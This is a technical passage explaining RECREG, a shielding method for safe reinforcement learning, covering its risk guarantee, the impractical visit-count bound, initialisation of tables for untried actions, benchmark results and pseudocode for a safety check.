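*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a risk estimate, a backup policy and a guarantee based on visit counts. The method is a form of shielding, in which a program monitors the agent and replaces actions that could break a safety rule. Like the normative restraining bolts, it uses a state machine to track progress towards a violation.

The tabular version learns a task table for reward and a backup table for cost, where the cost is 1 for reaching an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. On each step:

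1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The program estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes this action and then follows the backup policy.
3. If this risk is below the step's limit, ε_t, the agent carries out the proposal. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action, and the program moves the task value of the rejected proposal towards 0.
4. The program updates its tables with the result.

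The risk in step 2 depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues note that a critic trained on the behaviour of a reckless agent may rate even a cautious action as unsafe, because reckless actions followed it in the data. They therefore train the critic on the behaviour of an agent that the critic already restricts. Goodall and Belardinelli instead assume that the backup policy takes over, so their check tests whether the agent could still recover after this step.

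#### The guarantee

The designer chooses a total risk, ε, and divides it among the steps so that their limits add up to at most ε. For an episode of 40 steps and a total of 4%, each step could have a limit of 0.1%. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the risk over the whole run stays within ε if the backup policy is safe enough from the start and every risk comparison is correct.

The proof starts from the last proposal that the program allowed. The backup policy is in control from then on, so the remaining risk is below that step's limit. The earlier steps add at most their own limits, so the total risk is at most ε, however bad the task policy is.

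The comparisons are the hard part, and RECREG has three modes for making them. In exact mode, the program has all the transition probabilities. In model-based mode, it estimates them from counts. In model-free mode, it learns the risk directly in another table. All three modes look only a limited number of steps ahead, H. This is enough if an action that is too risky in the long run is also too risky within H steps. For example, a car that can no longer stop in time will soon hit the obstacle.

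To allow for error in model-based mode, the program approves an action only if its estimated risk is at most ε_t − ε′. The guarantee needs every estimated distribution to be within ε′/H of the true one, which the proof secures by requiring

n(s,a) ≥ (2H²/ε′²) × log(|S||A|(2^|S| − 2)/δ)

for every pair. An inequality earlier in the proof appears to have its exponent upside down, but this formula has the usual form.

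For Media Streaming, which has 20 states and two actions, the theorem requires about 5.4 billion tries of each of the 40 state-action pairs when H = 5, ε′ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.0001. At about 1,300 steps a second, the fastest speed reported for model-based mode on this task, collecting them would take more than five years. The training runs took between a few minutes and several hours, so the theorem can't explain their results.

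It also requires enough tries of every state-action pair, including the dangerous ones that a good shield blocks. In the published settings, the backup policy explores at random and may supply some of the missing tries, but each one carries the risk that the shield was meant to remove.

#### Pairs with no visits

For an untried pair, both counts behind an estimated transition probability are 0, so the estimate is 0/0. Goodall and Belardinelli give no rule for this case. Their theorem applies only once every pair has enough visits, but the program must handle untried pairs before then. The *RECREG* page in the documentation for MASA, the software library that contains the method, describes the tables but doesn't state their starting values.

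In the convergence proof, every entry of the backup table starts at 0, the best possible cost. If the robot used such a table after learning from its log, "left" and "right" would have positive costs at J and "through" would still have 0, so the backup policy itself would choose "through". If the model-free risk table also started at 0, the program would estimate the risk of "forward" as 0 and approve it. An agent that keeps learning, as RECREG's does, would correct these entries after trying the actions.

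Starting the backup table at the worst cost would make some safe actions look unsafe permanently, because the method doesn't discount costs before a violation. For example, if a robot patrols two rooms forever without breaking a rule and both entries start at 10, each target is 0 + 1 × 10 = 10, so the entries never fall. Starting at 0 avoids this but makes untried actions look safe. No single starting value avoids both errors, so the program needs a separate record of which state-action pairs it has tried. It could then treat an untried action as certain to fail in the risk comparison and exclude it from the backup policy's choices.

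The task table has a similar weakness. Moving a rejected action's value towards 0 discourages the action if rewards are never negative, as the proofs assume. But in Media Streaming the agent gets −1 for filling quickly and 0 otherwise, so 0 is the highest value in the table. The program may use a lower target for this task, since the MASA documentation describes the target for rejected actions only as pessimistic. Either way, the shield blocks the action.

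#### Results

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method with ten random seeds per environment. Each cell below gives the share of episodes without a violation, followed by the average return:

| Environment | States | Required | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 20 | 96% | 95.1%, −21.4 | 98.5%, −22.9 | 96.1%, −21.7 |
| Bridge Crossing | 400 | 95% | 100%, 1.00 | 99.8%, 1.00 | 99.8%, 1.00 |
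| Mini Pac-Man | 8,124 | 99% | 99.7%, 1.00 | 98.4%, 0.06 | 89.4%, 0.91 |

By comparison, ordinary Q-learning emptied the buffer in every Media Streaming episode and avoided violations in only 37% of Bridge Crossing episodes.

Mini Pac-Man is the most informative case because it has over 40,000 state-action pairs. When the agent knew the transition probabilities, it was safe and nearly always got the food. When it had to learn them, it either stayed fairly safe and got almost nothing, or got the food and broke the safety rule in about one episode in ten. The game and the rule were the same throughout, so the difference comes from what the agent had to learn. Goodall and Belardinelli likewise attribute most shortfalls to estimation and exploration in larger state spaces.

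All these figures come from the last 100 episodes of training. They show that the method can work well with far fewer tries than the number in the theorem, but they don't show how many violations occurred early on, when most visit counts were low.

### The complete check

The pseudocode below combines the visit counts, the treatment of successors and the fallback. It suits rules that the robot should never break. For a world like Media Streaming, the designer would replace the verdicts with risk estimates and keep the condition on visit counts.

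The verdicts are ordered REJECTED < UNKNOWN < APPROVED. The list next(s,a) contains the states that the action led to in earlier records. In a deterministic world, N is 1, and a single record can supply both the list and the test.

```
grade(s, a):
    v = the derived violation count, or else the highest on record
    n = separate tries of (s, a) under the current rules and layout
    if v exists and v > 0:                        return REJECTED
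    if n < N:                                     return UNKNOWN
    if a try led to a state not in next(s, a):    return UNKNOWN
    return APPROVED

build_verdicts():
    for every pair (s, a):
        verdict[s, a] = grade(s, a)
    repeat until no verdict changes:
        for every pair (s, a), and every t in next(s, a)
                               where the episode continues:
            best = the highest verdict among the actions in t
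            verdict[s, a] = the lower of verdict[s, a] and best

choose(s, proposed):
    if verdict[s, proposed] is APPROVED:    return proposed
    report s, proposed, its verdict, v and n
    if some action in s is APPROVED:        return one of those
    return fallback(s)
```

The loop always finishes because each verdict can only fall, and at most twice. The program should run build_verdicts again whenever the data, the rules or the layout change.

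With the robot's log and N = 1, the check approves only "stop", so if the robot proposes "forward" in the corridor, it stops instead. If someone puts the robot down at J and it proposes "through", the program reports the action as unknown, with no tries, and the fallback turns left.
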